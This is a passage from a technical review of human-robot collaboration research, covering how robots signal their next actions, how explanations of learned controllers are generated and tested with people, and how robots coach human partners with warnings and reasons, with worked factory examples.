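A robot can also signal its next action without speaking, which matters where the noise of a press would drown out a voice. Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Proactivity*, used the robot's own movement. A person carried an object towards one of four handover points, and a wheeled robot came to meet them. When the robot's nearest point differed from the one the person seemed to be heading for, it steered towards

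γ × (nearest point) + (1 − γ) × (person's predicted point),

where γ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the directions involved. If the points are two metres apart and γ is 0.7, the robot heads for a spot 0.6 metres from the one it prefers. If the person doesn't change course, the robot slows down and asks them to choose between the two. It therefore speaks only when movement has failed.

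Thirty people aged 20 to 64 did four runs with this robot, four with one that followed their current position, and four with one that followed their predicted position. Bo and colleagues report that people could interpret the robot's movements and that these signals improved coordination. They left a comparison with speech or gestures for later work, so the study cannot show which is clearer. A neural network predicted where the person would walk, but the robot's direction came from a written formula. On a factory floor with several people, each might think the robot's swerve was meant for them.

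A display can show what the robot has recognized, so that the person can infer its next action. In *An analysis of the role of different levels of exchange of explicit information* (San Martin, Kildal and Lazkano, 2025), 24 participants built structures from blocks with a robot arm. Participants had the pillars within reach, and the arm had the bridges and triangles. Each participant wore a headset that tracked their gaze and projected images into their view. If they looked at a block for 0.6 seconds, the system treated this as a request for that block and played a sound to confirm that it had identified it.

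The participants tried three levels of information and preferred the middle one, which showed how the robot interpreted their intentions but let it act without further approval. At the highest level, they also had to tell it when to move. Some confirmation seems necessary, because the neural network that recognised the blocks scored only 0.72 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure. But people may prefer a display that saves them effort even if another would help them better predict the arm's movements.

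Touch can also convey a robot's state. In *Effect of presenting robot hand stiffness to human arm on human-robot collaborative assembly tasks*, the robot's arm became stiff in a particular direction when it could hold a part firmly, and yielded when the person could move it. This shortened assembly time significantly. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a similar signal during simple handovers improved trust ratings but saved little time. The signal may have been more useful in assembly because a person must know that the arm will hold before pushing against it.

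### An exchange at the conveyor

Suppose the conveyor robot from the earlier examples now shares its work with the operator. Parts arrive in pairs, ten pairs a minute. The robot says it will inspect the left part and asks the operator to inspect the right one. The operator reaches right, the arm moves left, and a few seconds later the robot reports that the left part has passed. The first message settles where each of them will reach and who is responsible for which part, and the second tells the operator the result of the robot's inspection.

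Then the feed sensor fails, as in the earlier example. The robot now always waits, so it inspects nothing and announces nothing. If the operator keeps to the right-hand parts, ten parts a minute go uninspected. The earlier messages have made this more likely, since without them the operator might have glanced at both sides. A failure just after an announcement is worse, because the operator has been told that the robot is handling a part that it will now ignore.

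Engineers could have the robot withdraw an announcement if it does not start the step within two seconds. A message such as "I am not inspecting the left part" would return the responsibility to the operator. The operator would still not know why the robot had stopped or what it would do with the next pair.

A robot can also announce something it cannot do. Matsumoto and Riek (2022), in *Shared Control in Human Robot Teaming*, imagine a factory worker who attaches a component underneath a part while a Baxter robot holds the part up. In a new version of the product, the part is slightly different where the robot grips it. The worker reasonably assumes the robot will adapt, as most people would, but its grip may fail. If the robot announced "I'll hold the part", it would reinforce that assumption. Matsumoto and Riek suggest the robot should communicate its uncertainty and the level of risk,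 but acknowledge that robots are also poor at estimating their own performance on unfamiliar tasks.

### Interruptions and broken announcements

Each message also takes some of the listener's attention. Matsumoto and Riek report that clinicians in emergency departments are interrupted as often as every four minutes, which adds to their mental load and makes errors more likely. A robot that announced one step per one-minute cycle would speak four times as often. Expected messages are probably less disruptive than a colleague's questions, but the operator may stop listening to them. People also want different amounts of detail, so one worker may want to hear about every step while another only wants to hear when the robot has finished a whole set.

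Speech can reduce workload if it gives people information they already need. *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (2025) describes a trial with healthcare workers at a realistic medical training event. During simulated resuscitations, a robotic crash cart used blinking lights or speech to guide them to the emergency supplies it held. Compared with an ordinary cart, spoken guidance significantly reduced mental demand and effort. The workers had to find the supplies anyway, so the messages replaced a search. However, the messages covered only the location of supplies, not the robot's next action.

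*Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) proposes a method for deciding whether and when a robot should communicate, because too much communication can degrade performance. For example, if a message takes two seconds of the operator's attention and a wrong expectation wastes 30 seconds of work, the robot should speak when the chance of a wrong expectation exceeds 2/30, or about 7%. An operator who mispredicts 4% of the robot's actions would be better off without a message before every action. But the robot should speak when it is about to do something the operator has always mispredicted, or when a wrong guess could injure someone. To apply this rule, the robot needs a second-order model, which is an estimate of what the operator expects.

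Nikolaidis and colleagues also point out that once teams understand the task, they can speak less and use signals that take less effort, such as touch. For repeated work, they suggest that it may sometimes be better to let people see the robot fail using their preferred method than to argue with them during the task. That seems reasonable when the failure is a table stuck in a doorway, but less so when it is a jammed press.

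A robot with a learned controller may also switch to a different part while it is announcing its choice. A network that sends 20 commands a second sends 40 during a two-second announcement. If each command has a 1% chance of switching the arm to a different part, the chance that the arm is still heading for the announced part at the end is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. About one announcement in three would be wrong before it finished. A projected outline around the chosen part could keep up with such changes, but if it flickered between two parts, the operator would know only to stay away from both.

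If a slower layer above the network selects the parts, engineers could instead have that layer announce each choice and keep to it until the arm has finished or a safety stop intervenes. The arm would then sometimes continue with a part after a better choice had appeared, but this seems acceptable in exchange for announcements that operators can rely on.

Retraining disrupts these announcements less than it disrupts a practised routine, because each announcement reports the current choice. It can still make them wrong if the new policy includes an action that nobody wrote a phrase for. If the arm at the press learns to nudge overlapping blanks but its only template is "I'll pick the blank on the left", it will announce that and then push the bin.

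## Tests of controllers that explain their policy

Policy explanation is meant to teach operators what a controller does in general, so that they can predict its actions. An operator who knew that the arm at the press nudges overlapping blanks would not need an announcement each time, and could predict the nudge even if nobody had written a phrase for it. A single sentence about the policy can cover thousands of states, but it has to be true and the operator has to be able to apply it. Studies often test only one of these two conditions.

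### From a log to a sentence

In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) built a system that explains a robot's policy from a record of its behaviour, since reading the robot's code may not reveal how it behaves.

Programmers first annotate the code, marking the variables that make up the state and the functions that carry out actions, such as inspecting a part. As the robot works, or runs in a simulator, the annotated code logs each state and the robot's action there. This also works for a neural network, because the network's choice must still pass through a programmer-written function before the arm moves. The system uses the log to build a model of behaviour, which maps the states the robot has visited, its actions in each one and the states that followed.

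Engineers also supply predicates, each with a phrase such as "the feed signal is on". When someone asks a question, the system picks out a set of states. For "When do you inspect the part?", these are the logged states in which the robot inspected the part. The system checks which predicates are true in each of these states and in each of the other logged states. This gives it a list of combinations of predicates that the description should cover and a list that it should exclude.

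These lists can be long, so the system shortens the description with Quine-McCluskey minimisation, a method from the 1950s for simplifying logical expressions. The algorithm merges pairs of combinations that differ in only one predicate and drops that predicate. It repeats this until no more combinations can be merged, then chooses the smallest set of merged combinations that covers all the original ones. For instance, if the robot inspects grey and blue parts alike, the description omits colour. A template then joins the remaining phrases into a sentence.

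Besch and colleagues tested a household arm that could explain a missing condition only because engineers had listed the conditions for every action. In Hayes and Shah's system, engineers supply only the vocabulary. The system works out the conditions from the log, so it can describe a learned policy whose conditions nobody knows in advance.

### Three questions at the conveyor

People can ask the system when the robot takes an action, what it will do under certain conditions, and why it didn't take an action. To answer what the robot will do, the system finds the logged states that match the conditions and reports the robot's actions in them. To answer why the robot didn't take an action, the system compares the current state with the states in which the robot does take it and describes the difference.

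Suppose the conveyor robot has detected a part within reach but is waiting because the feed signal is off. The operator asks, "Why didn't you inspect the part?" Each state is written as three digits, 1 for true and 0 for false, for the predicates feed on, part detected and part within reach, in that order. The present state is 011, and the robot inspects in state 111. The two states differ only in the first predicate, so the minimised description contains only that predicate, and the template produces "I didn't inspect the part because the feed signal is off."

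The "what" question would have been less useful here, because an operator who doesn't know that the feed signal matters has no reason to ask what the robot will do when the signal is off. After a surprise, an operator would naturally ask "why didn't you", but by then the mismatch has already happened.

The answer to "When do you inspect the part?" should state the whole rule, but the system may leave some of it out. Suppose a light sensor detects whether something is within reach, and in every logged case where it did, the camera had also detected a part. The log then contains no example of 101, where the feed is on and something is within reach but the camera has detected nothing. The answer depends on how the algorithm treats combinations that never occurred. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) adapts the method to teams of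 robots and gives the algorithm only the two lists, so the algorithm can treat any combination on neither list as fitting the rule or not. It can then merge 111 with 101 and drop "part detected", which leaves "I inspect the part when the feed signal is on and the part is within reach."

This sentence is shorter than the full rule and correct for every state in the log, but it is wrong once the camera lens gets dirty. The light sensor still registers the part, so the operator expects an inspection, but the camera detects nothing and the robot waits.

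A log from a quiet shift in which the feed never stopped would be worse. Every combination with the feed off would then be free, and the description would shrink to "I inspect the part when it is within reach." This would confirm roughly what the operator already wrongly believed. To prevent this, engineers could run the robot in a simulator with stopped belts and failed sensors before generating explanations. They could also set the algorithm to treat unobserved combinations as waiting. The description would then keep all three predicates, but it would describe the robot as waiting in states where nobody has seen what it does.

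### Overstatement and understatement

An explanation overstates an action when it leads people to expect the action in states where the robot does something else (false positives). It understates the action when it leaves out states where the robot takes it (false negatives). The table gives illustrative counts for 1,000 decisions by the conveyor robot while the feed sensor is working. One part in ten is blue, and the robot inspects blue parts like any others. The last explanation could come from a log that contained only grey parts, if the engineers assumed that the robot waits in any combination of conditions missing from the log.

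| Explanation: "I inspect the part when…" | Inspection expected, robot inspects | Inspection expected, robot waits (false positive) | Wait expected, robot inspects (false negative) | Wait expected, robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "…the feed signal is on and the part is within reach" | 560 | 0 | 0 | 440 |
| "…it is within reach" | 560 | 40 | 0 | 400 |
| "…the feed signal is on and a grey part is within reach" | 504 | 0 | 56 | 440 |

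The overstated explanation is right 96% of the time and the understated one 94.4%, but their errors have different consequences. An operator who relies on the overstated one will sometimes wait for an inspection that doesn't happen, while one who relies on the understated explanation may reach for a blue part just as the arm moves towards it. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, so anyone who tests explanations should report the two kinds of error separately, at least for actions that move the machine.

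A missing predicate also causes errors. If the network waits whenever sunlight falls on the belt, and no engineer wrote a predicate for sunlight, then the robot sometimes inspects and sometimes waits under the same combination of predicates. Boggess and colleagues' version counts the robot as inspecting under that combination if it ever did so, and the explanation therefore overstates when the robot inspects. If an operator asked why the robot hadn't inspected a part, the system would find no difference between that situation and those in which the robot inspects.

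### Tests of the generated sentences

Hayes and Shah compared the system's descriptions with experts' descriptions in three simulated tasks: delivering items, balancing a pole on a cart and inspecting parts. The inspection controller followed hand-written conditions. The other two controllers were learned, one as a table of states and actions and the other as a deep neural network. A close match shows that the system can describe a controller as an expert would. But no operators used the descriptions to predict anything, so the suggestion that the system helps non-experts diagnose faults remained untested.

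Boggess and colleagues did test people, using a learned policy for a simulated rescue team. A drone and two ground vehicles had to rescue a victim, put out a fire and clear an obstacle, and some jobs needed two robots at once. A direct adaptation of Hayes and Shah's method explained this policy badly. Its answer to when the drone rescues the victim included whether one of the ground vehicles had detected the fire, which is irrelevant, and left out that a ground vehicle has to help. The improved version uses engineers' knowledge of which robots and predicates matter for each job, and ignores the rest.

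This filter also greatly reduces computation, which can grow exponentially with the number of predicates. With three robots and six predicates each, the theoretical upper limit is about 134 million units of work. Keeping only the two predicates about the victim lowers the limit to about 400. In a larger task with four robots, the unfiltered version could not answer a "when" question within an hour, while the filtered version took 31 milliseconds.

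The 116 participants, recruited through university mailing lists, answered six questions with each version. They averaged 2.3 correct answers with the unfiltered explanations and 5.2 with the filtered ones. The study had no group without explanations, but the sample questions allow a rough estimate of how such a group would score by guessing. The questions about "when" and "why not" explanations had yes-or-no answers, and the "what" question offered five actions and "I don't know". If all six questions followed this format, someone who guessed without choosing "I don't know" would average 4 × ½ + 2 × ⅕ = 2.4 correct answers. The unfiltered explanations therefore seem not to have helped, even though the same procedure gives a clear answer for a single conveyor robot.

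Participants could see each explanation while they answered, so the test measured whether people can apply a sentence to a picture. An operator would have to remember the sentence weeks later. In another part of the study, participants got an average of 1.8 of 2 questions right with a chart of the robots' tasks and 0.9 with an animation, but they rated the chart significantly higher on only one of seven qualities.

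*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) applied the same three questions to robots that each make their own decisions. It reports that participants correctly answered more prediction questions of every type than they did with a baseline explanation. Because the comparison is again with a poorer explanation, it doesn't show how much people could have predicted just by watching the robots.

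What a test shows also depends on whose action participants have to predict. In the human study designed for *ReShap* (2026), people see a moment from an Atari game and a readable version of the policy, and work out what the agent would do according to that version. A high score would show that people can follow the readable version. If that version stands in for a network, someone still has to check that the network follows it.

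### Explaining one decision at a time

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test closer to the operator's problem. They explained a learned controller's individual decisions and asked people to predict its next ones. The controller played a simple strategy game in which a tank chooses what to attack, and had learned from 30,000 games. None of the 124 participants, all at Oregon State University, was studying computer science or had taken a course in AI, though 97 had played games of this kind.

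One group saw "reward bars", which break the controller's expected score into parts:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the expected future score for action a in state s, and each Q_c is the share from one source, such as damage to enemy forts. At the press, picking an overlapping blank would have a bar of +0.9 for seated blanks and one of −2.0 for jams. Nudging first would have +0.99 and −0.2. An operator could see at a glance that the jams make the difference, which the totals of −1.1 and 0.79 do not reveal.

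Another group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the situation that most affect the controller's estimates. A program made these maps by altering one thing at a time, for example by turning a friendly object into an enemy or changing its health by 30%, and measuring how much each estimate changed. On the conveyor, a map like this might highlight the feed signal. The operator could not tell from it whether the robot waits when the signal is on or off, because the brightness shows only the size of the change. A third group saw both kinds of explanation, and a fourth saw neither.

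At each of 14 decisions, participants clicked on the object they thought the tank would attack and gave their reason. They saw the tank's choice and the explanation only after answering, so an explanation could help only with later predictions, as it would in a plant. At the end, participants wrote descriptions of how the controller worked, which the researchers scored.

Only the group with both kinds of explanation described the controller significantly better than the group with neither. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), the conference version of the study, reports p = 0.005 for this comparison. But using both explanations was disproportionately tiring, and at some decisions this group predicted the next action less accurately than every other group.

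Chance may explain part of that last result. If the four groups had predicted equally well, each would still have come last on three or four of the 14 decisions on average. It is safer to conclude that the combined explanation did not reliably improve prediction than that it made prediction worse overall.

The scoring may help explain why people could describe the controller better but not predict it better. Anderson and colleagues gave full marks for four ideas, including that the tank tries to maximise its score and that it attacks enemies, not friends. Somebody can know all this and still not know which of two enemy forts the tank will choose. The designers also wanted the controller to follow these principles, so the score measures agreement with the engineers' intentions. An accurate account of an odd habit the network picked up in training might have earned nothing.

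Participants had up to 12 minutes for the first decision and up to 8 for each later one, whereas operators at a press would have a few seconds. Operators could study reward bars after a shift, perhaps for the few decisions that surprised them most, but could hardly use them while the arm was moving.

### Behaviour trees and a four-tank plant

A newer approach replaces the network's calculations with a readable plan. *Mental Model Alignment* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns recorded runs of a learned controller into a behaviour tree, a diagram that splits a task into smaller goals and gives a backup plan for when the first one fails. A program looks for the most important steps in the recordings and builds branches around them. It then prunes branches that contribute little, since people can keep only a few levels in mind.

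Most of their evaluation is technical. On six Atari games, they measured "coverage", which is how closely the tree's actions match those in recorded runs of the network. Their tree did better than three alternatives in every game. But coverage gives more weight to high-scoring runs, and an operator needs the explanation most when things are going badly. The weight falls by a constant factor from each run to the next best. If that factor were 0.9, the best five of 20 runs would get 47% of the weight and the worst five 10%.

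The trees also played the games themselves. In Pong, the tree averaged 18.9 points and the network it was supposed to explain averaged 17.9. The tree also did slightly better in Freeway. This is encouraging if the plant wants to replace the network with a tree that people could read. But a tree that outscores the network must be choosing different actions somewhere, so it is an imperfect explanation of the network.

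Only ten people took part in the test of understanding. They answered single-choice questions after studying each explanation, and scored 85% with the behaviour trees and between 65% and 75% with the alternatives. They also reported less mental effort with the behaviour trees. The paper says the questions tested factual understanding, so they may not have involved predicting actions. It reports no significance test and does not describe the participants. There is little support for its claim that the method significantly enhances trust and usability in real-world applications.

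In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a system much more like an industrial process. A neural network controls two pumps to keep the water in two lower tanks at target levels that operators can change. The water also passes through two upper tanks, so each pump affects both levels, and a level may at first move the wrong way when its target changes. The plant is simulated, but the controller was learned in a million training steps.

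The operator types a question in ordinary language, and a language model chooses a suitable tool. One tool estimates which readings most influenced a pump's voltage, and another forecasts the rewards the controller can expect. Other tools simulate an alternative, such as a fixed voltage, a simple on-off controller or a "more conservative" version of the same behaviour. For a conservative version, the program calculates

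new voltage = last new voltage + α × (original voltage − last new voltage),

where α is less than 1. If the network raised a voltage from 2 to 4 in one step, then with α = 0.3 the new version would go to 2.6 and then 3.02. Another language model explains the resulting graphs in words.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the system picks the right tool. With GPT-4.1 and a few worked examples, it did so for 97.5% of 90 questions they had prepared. They also counted the attempts it needed to write code for alternative controllers, and found that adding a second model to diagnose errors greatly reduced the failures. Then they read a selection of the explanations and judged them accurate and intuitive. They report no test with operators, so it is unknown whether using the system would help anyone predict the pumps' behavior better.

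One of Kim and colleagues' examples does suggest what an operator could gain. A level was moving the wrong way, and the question was whether the opposite pump action would be better. The simulation showed that it would immediately help that level but worsen the other, and control would suffer overall. Operators who saw only the first level might well have taken over from the controller. But the explanation covers only a single moment, because they left explanations of the whole policy for later work. Operators would have to work out for themselves when the same thing would happen again.

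### Explaining when to intervene

Many operators predict what a controller will do so that they can decide whether to take over. Suppose taking over from the arm at the press loses 1 unit of time and a jam loses 20. An operator who expects the arm to pick an overlapping blank straight away, with a 10% chance of a jam, faces an expected loss of 2 and should take over. If the arm will nudge the bin first, the chance is 1% and the expected loss is 0.2, so the operator should leave it alone. An operator who doesn't know about the nudge will keep taking over when it would be better to let the arm continue.

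Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, study a person's decision to stop a controller and take its place for a while, which incurs a penalty. They show the person a few recorded examples of the controller's behaviour beforehand, because there may be no time to explain it when the person has to decide. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) also favours demonstrations. It reports that earlier work found that numerical rewards overwhelm people when a policy is complex, and that examples of gradually increasing difficulty make the policy easier to learn.

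To choose the examples, Menkes and colleagues use a program as a substitute for the person. They train it on a candidate set and then calculate

score = (1/n) Σ log P(a|s),

where the sum runs over n other situations and P(a|s) is the probability that the program gives to the controller's actual action a in state s. If it gives every actual action a probability of 90%, the score is −0.11. At 50% it is −0.69, and a perfect predictor would score zero. A search procedure looks for the set of examples with the highest score.

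They tested this with 160 people and a simulated car on a four-lane highway. The car followed a well-trained policy in three lanes, but the researchers had given it a fault in the leftmost lane, where it would only accelerate or only brake. Participants watched five recorded drives from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set. They then saw ten pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. In five pairs, the car was about to act badly in one of the scenes. People who had seen the high-scoring set chose better (p = 0.02).

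This test uses human participants and a largely learned controller, and it measures a decision that operators really make. It is also quite forgiving, because participants had to take over in exactly one scene of each pair and so could not make the more common mistakes of always or never intervening. There was no group without examples, so the low-scoring set may have misled people more than the high-scoring set helped them. A pilot study gives some reason to worry about this, because when the examples included a crash, people tended to associate the controller with crashes and overlook its speed and lane changes.

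A controller could instead ask for help when it is uncertain, so the operator would not have to decide when to step in. However, Michelle Zhao (2026) found in *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment* that a robot's uncertainty only partly matched people's judgements of when to intervene. Operators who wait to be asked will therefore sometimes stand by when they think they should step in. Zhao suggests calibrating the robot's requests to people's preferences, although people can also be wrong about when a robot needs them.

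### Fluent explanations that do not match the policy

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the controller does and what its actions depend on. Readers cannot judge this from the wording, because a sentence such as "I inspect the part when it is within reach" is equally clear whichever log it came from.

Language models make the problem harder to notice. In *TalkToAgent*, programs calculate the graphs from the network, but a language model with information about how the four tanks work then writes the explanation. If it misread a graph, it could still produce a reason that makes sense to a process engineer. The system's checker examines the code for alternative controllers, not the explanations. Hayes and Shah's templates are stiffer and can express only what engineers wrote predicates for, but anyone can trace each phrase back to logged states.

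The simplest way to measure an explanation's faithfulness is to apply it to recorded states that were not used to generate it and count how often it gives the action the controller took. Coverage is a measure of this general kind. If the explanation is written in words, somebody must first turn it into a definite prediction for each state. Vague explanations fail at this step. For example, "I inspect parts when conditions are suitable" is consistent with any action the controller takes.

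An explanation that agrees with the policy on every recorded state may still be unfaithful if two variables always change together. In normal operation, the feed signal turns off whenever the belt stops, so the explanation "I wait when the belt is stopped" would match every action in the log, although the policy depends on the signal. To find the error, an engineer has to change one variable without the other, for instance by giving the network a recorded state with the signal switched to "off" and the belt still moving. If the action changes, the explanation is unfaithful.

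Even a faithful explanation helps only if people apply it correctly. Suppose an explanation matches the controller in 96% of decisions and the operator draws the right conclusion from it in 90%. With only two possible actions, the operator's predictions will be correct between 86% of the time, if the two kinds of error always fall on different decisions, and 94%, if they coincide as often as possible and cancel out. A prediction test like Anderson and colleagues' captures both kinds of error.

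An explanation can also become unfaithful after engineers retrain the network. With Hayes and Shah's method, they can collect a new log, generate the sentences again and show operators which ones have changed. The changed sentences are much easier to read than a list of recorded states, but they leave out any change that the predicates cannot express.

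## Experiments on policy dictation

An operator who can predict what the arm at the press will do may still reach into the bin at the wrong moment. In policy dictation, one party gives the other a standing rule. The controller might tell the operator never to refill the bin while blanks overlap, or the operator might tell the controller never to nudge oily blanks.

A rule can also make the other party easier to predict. An operator who has given the controller a rule knows what it will do wherever it obeys that rule, and one who has learned the controller's goal can often predict its next action. A bare instruction such as "stay behind the line" may keep the operator safe, but the operator learns much less about the controller from it. All of this works only if whoever gives the rule is right.

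### Supplying a missing reward

*Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) presented RARE, a method for a robot to correct its human partner's understanding of a task. The method treats a person's poor choices as sound reasoning from an incomplete reward function. If the robot can infer which reward the person doesn't know about, it can tell them about it.

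In their example, a person walks around a grid where entering the top left cell earns 10 points and entering the top right cell earns 100. Someone who heads for the top left may be planning badly or may not know about the 100 points. RARE always assumes the latter. The robot has a policy for each set of rewards the person might know about: neither, only the 10, only the 100, or both. It compares the person's steps with each policy and scores each hypothesis by

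P(oᵢ|s) = exp(P(T|oᵢ)) / Σ exp(P(T|oⱼ)),

where s is the current state, T is the sequence of steps the robot has seen, and P(T|oᵢ) is the probability of those steps if hypothesis oᵢ is true. The sum runs over all the hypotheses.

This score can never be very decisive. P(T|oᵢ) is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. With two hypotheses, the score is highest when the person's steps are certain under one and impossible under the other:

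e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = e / (1 + e) ≈ 0.73.

The impossible hypothesis still gets 27%. With all four hypotheses in the grid, the maximum is e/(e + 3), or about 0.48.

More evidence can even lower the score. If each step has a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under another, the first hypothesis scores 60% after one step. After ten steps, the likelihoods are 0.35 and 0.001, and the first hypothesis scores 59%. Bayes' rule with equal starting probabilities would give 64% and then 99.7%. Putting the logarithm of each likelihood in the exponent would make the score identical to Bayes' rule. RARE treats each score as one observation in a longer calculation, so the robot can still become more confident by combining scores from several moments, but each score adds little confidence.

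To choose what to say, the robot simulates what the person will probably do next and adds up the true rewards. It repeats the simulation with one missing reward added at a time, and picks the addition that raises the total most. In the grid, mentioning the 100 points raises the total from 10 to 100. The robot then fills in a template with the person's action, the failure it will lead to and the reason. At the press, the message might be "If you pick that blank, the press may jam, and a jam costs as much as 20 good parts." The operator could also predict from this that the arm will nudge overlapping blanks.

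Adding one reward at a time can miss a problem that takes two facts to solve. Suppose there are fires at the two nearest exits and the person knows about neither. Telling them about one fire would only send them into the other. The number of hypotheses also doubles with every reward, so ten rewards require 1,024 policies. Tabrez and colleagues acknowledge that the method quickly becomes intractable and that it doesn't cover people who believe in a reward that doesn't exist.

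### Warnings with and without a reason

The experiment on RARE involved 26 people from a university, all with backgrounds in science, engineering or mathematics. Each worked with an industrial robot arm called Sawyer to fill a six-by-six board with coloured blocks, as in Sudoku. No colour could appear twice in the same row or touch itself, even diagonally. The partners did not take turns. Each started at their own edge and worked towards the middle, so their last rows had to fit together. The robot had been trained on every solution. Before placing a block, participants had to set it down in a staging area and solve a multiplication problem, which gave the robot time to object.

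Ten participants heard only that their move would make the game impossible to finish, and another ten also heard which rule it would eventually break. The other six made no mistakes, so the robot never interrupted them. They are a poor comparison group because they may have been better at the game.

Eight of the ten people who heard a warning without a reason went on to make a move that ended the game, compared with two of the ten who also heard a reason. The researchers report no significance test, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives p = 0.02. They had not expected a difference, because the robot warned everyone before that move. In the survey afterwards, people who had heard no reason said they had not trusted the robot. Of the two who ignored a reason, one had been too absorbed in the game to listen, and the other had started to treat the robot as a competitor.

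The experiment is good evidence for giving reasons but weaker evidence for RARE's account of why people make mistakes. The researchers had explained both colour rules and used short puzzles to check that participants understood them, so most mistakes probably came from failing to plan several moves ahead rather than from a missing reward. A reason may have helped by showing participants where the problem would arise. The experiment did not require participants to predict the robot's own moves.

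### Describing what to avoid

Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2025), in *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching*, developed a method called SPEAR that can correct several parts of a person's reward function in one message. It finds the states where the person's likely plan would go wrong, then looks for the cheapest set of phrases that covers them all. Each phrase is a predicate such as "in the central hallway". The program minimises

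Σ cⱼxⱼ + L Σ Σ vₖⱼxⱼ,

where xⱼ is 1 if the message includes phrase j and 0 if not, cⱼ is the cost of the phrase (its length, for instance), and vₖⱼ is 1 if the phrase also covers step k of the route the person ought to take. L is a large penalty, so the program avoids warning people away from the right route. Every dangerous state must fall under at least one chosen phrase.

Suppose a plant's north aisle has leaks at bays 3 and 5, and a maintenance worker should take the south aisle. The message "The north aisle is closed" covers both leaks and has a penalty of 1, while naming the two bays separately has a penalty of 2. SPEAR would choose the shorter message, even though it also rules out bay 4, which is safe. If the worker's best route crossed the north aisle at bay 4, the shorter message would have a penalty of 1 + L, and SPEAR would name the bays instead. If every available phrase overlapped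 with the best route, SPEAR would look for another route that the phrases could describe.

This deliberate overstatement works well for one journey but is riskier as a lasting rule. The worker now believes that bay 4 is closed and may avoid it the next day when somebody needs the fire extinguisher there. Such messages should therefore include an expiry time.

In tests on a simulated burning building, SPEAR's messages substantially raised the rewards of simulated people trying to escape. SPEAR could choose among nearly 10,000 phrases in under 50 seconds, whereas the minimisation method in Hayes and Shah's explanation system took one to two minutes with ten predicates. The phrase and predicate counts may not be comparable, because SPEAR's count can include combinations of simpler phrases, and thirteen simple phrases give 8,191 combinations.

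Twelve graduate researchers in AI and robotics compared SPEAR's broad messages with exact descriptions and with raw coordinates. In one scenario, where a robot was clearing a table, the broad message was that putting cereals in the trash can was bad, while the exact description named the red and purple cereals. Nine of the 12 said they would choose the broad messages for further tasks. But in one simple navigation task, participants preferred the coordinates to the exact description.

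A second study compared giving people reasons with giving them a plan. Thirty-eight people recruited online worked through five illustrated tasks and chose what the person or robot in each picture should do. Half then received a step-by-step plan, and half received a SPEAR message about good or bad outcomes. Afterwards, the plan group chose the right action in 4.74 of the five tasks on average and the SPEAR group in 4.31, which is not a significant difference. But the SPEAR group understood the situation correctly in 4.11 tasks, against 1.82 for the plan group, partly because the messages included facts that the plans left out. The SPEAR group also trusted the system more, rating it 5.83 out of 7 against 4.66.

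One participant in the plan group wrote, "I followed the directions from the agent closely and ignored what I first selected." Following directions works as long as they are right and cover the situation. An operator given the plan "move one cell to the right" can't tell from it what to do if somebody has parked a pallet there, but one who knows which areas are dangerous can find another way. The study didn't test how people handled a change like this, which would have been a better measure of whether they had learned a rule.

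### Arrows and heat maps

In *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, Luebbers (2024) compared similar kinds of guidance during a live task. Nineteen people wore headsets that projected a version of the computer game Minesweeper onto the floor. They walked around a grid of 45 boxes looking for four hidden mines, while a virtual drone flew ahead and scanned the boxes with an unreliable sensor. The drone's controller recalculated its policy every turn from a written model of the game rather than learning it from data.

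In one round, arrows showed participants where to go and where to defuse a mine (prescriptive guidance, in Luebbers's terms). In another, colours showed the probability that each box held a mine (descriptive guidance). A third round combined the two.

The colours contained information that an arrow cannot convey. The sensor reported a mine in 10% of empty boxes and missed 1% of real mines. If the drone started by treating all the boxes alike, the chance of a mine after one positive reading would be

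(4/45 × 0.99) / (4/45 × 0.99 + 41/45 × 0.10) ≈ 49%.

An arrow to that box looks just as certain as an arrow to a box that the drone has checked three times.

Participants took an average of 237 seconds with both kinds of guidance, 253 with arrows alone and 297 with colours alone. Only the difference between 237 and 297 is significant, and it may partly reflect practice because the combined round always came last. Luebbers alternated the order of the other two rounds, so those are safer to compare. People took less time per move with arrows (8.6 seconds against 10.4) but trusted the colours more. They were particularly annoyed when an arrow suddenly reversed. New readings justified these reversals, but people who saw only the arrow couldn't tell why the advice had changed.

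With arrows alone, participants who followed the advice more closely needed fewer moves. In the combined round, there was no significant link between following the advice and the number of moves. This might mean that people could depart from the advice sensibly once they could see the probabilities, but with 19 participants that interpretation is tentative. Participants followed the recommended path on 90% of moves with arrows alone and 83% with arrows and probabilities, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.056).

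### Why people follow advice

In later experiments, Luebbers looked at when a robot should justify a change in its advice. The robot's program compares the expected reward and route of its new recommendation with those of its last one, and offers a reason if the difference is large enough to be worth an interruption. Ten graduate students watched recordings of a treasure hunt and rated from 1 to 5 how useful a justification would be at various points. They gave an average of 4.16 for the program's timing, 2.74 for a justification every four turns and 2.34 for one every turn. The program assumes that people still expect whatever it last recommended, which would be wrong for an operator who had rejected that recommendation and made a different plan.

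The next experiment tested what the justification should contain. Participants recruited online searched a maze for treasure with advice from several drones, and Luebbers analysed data from 91 of them. One group saw a forecast of results, such as the new path reaching a treasure in fewer moves than the old one. A second group saw the probabilities of finding treasure on the map, and a third got advice without reasons.

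| Average | Forecasts | Probabilities on the map | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
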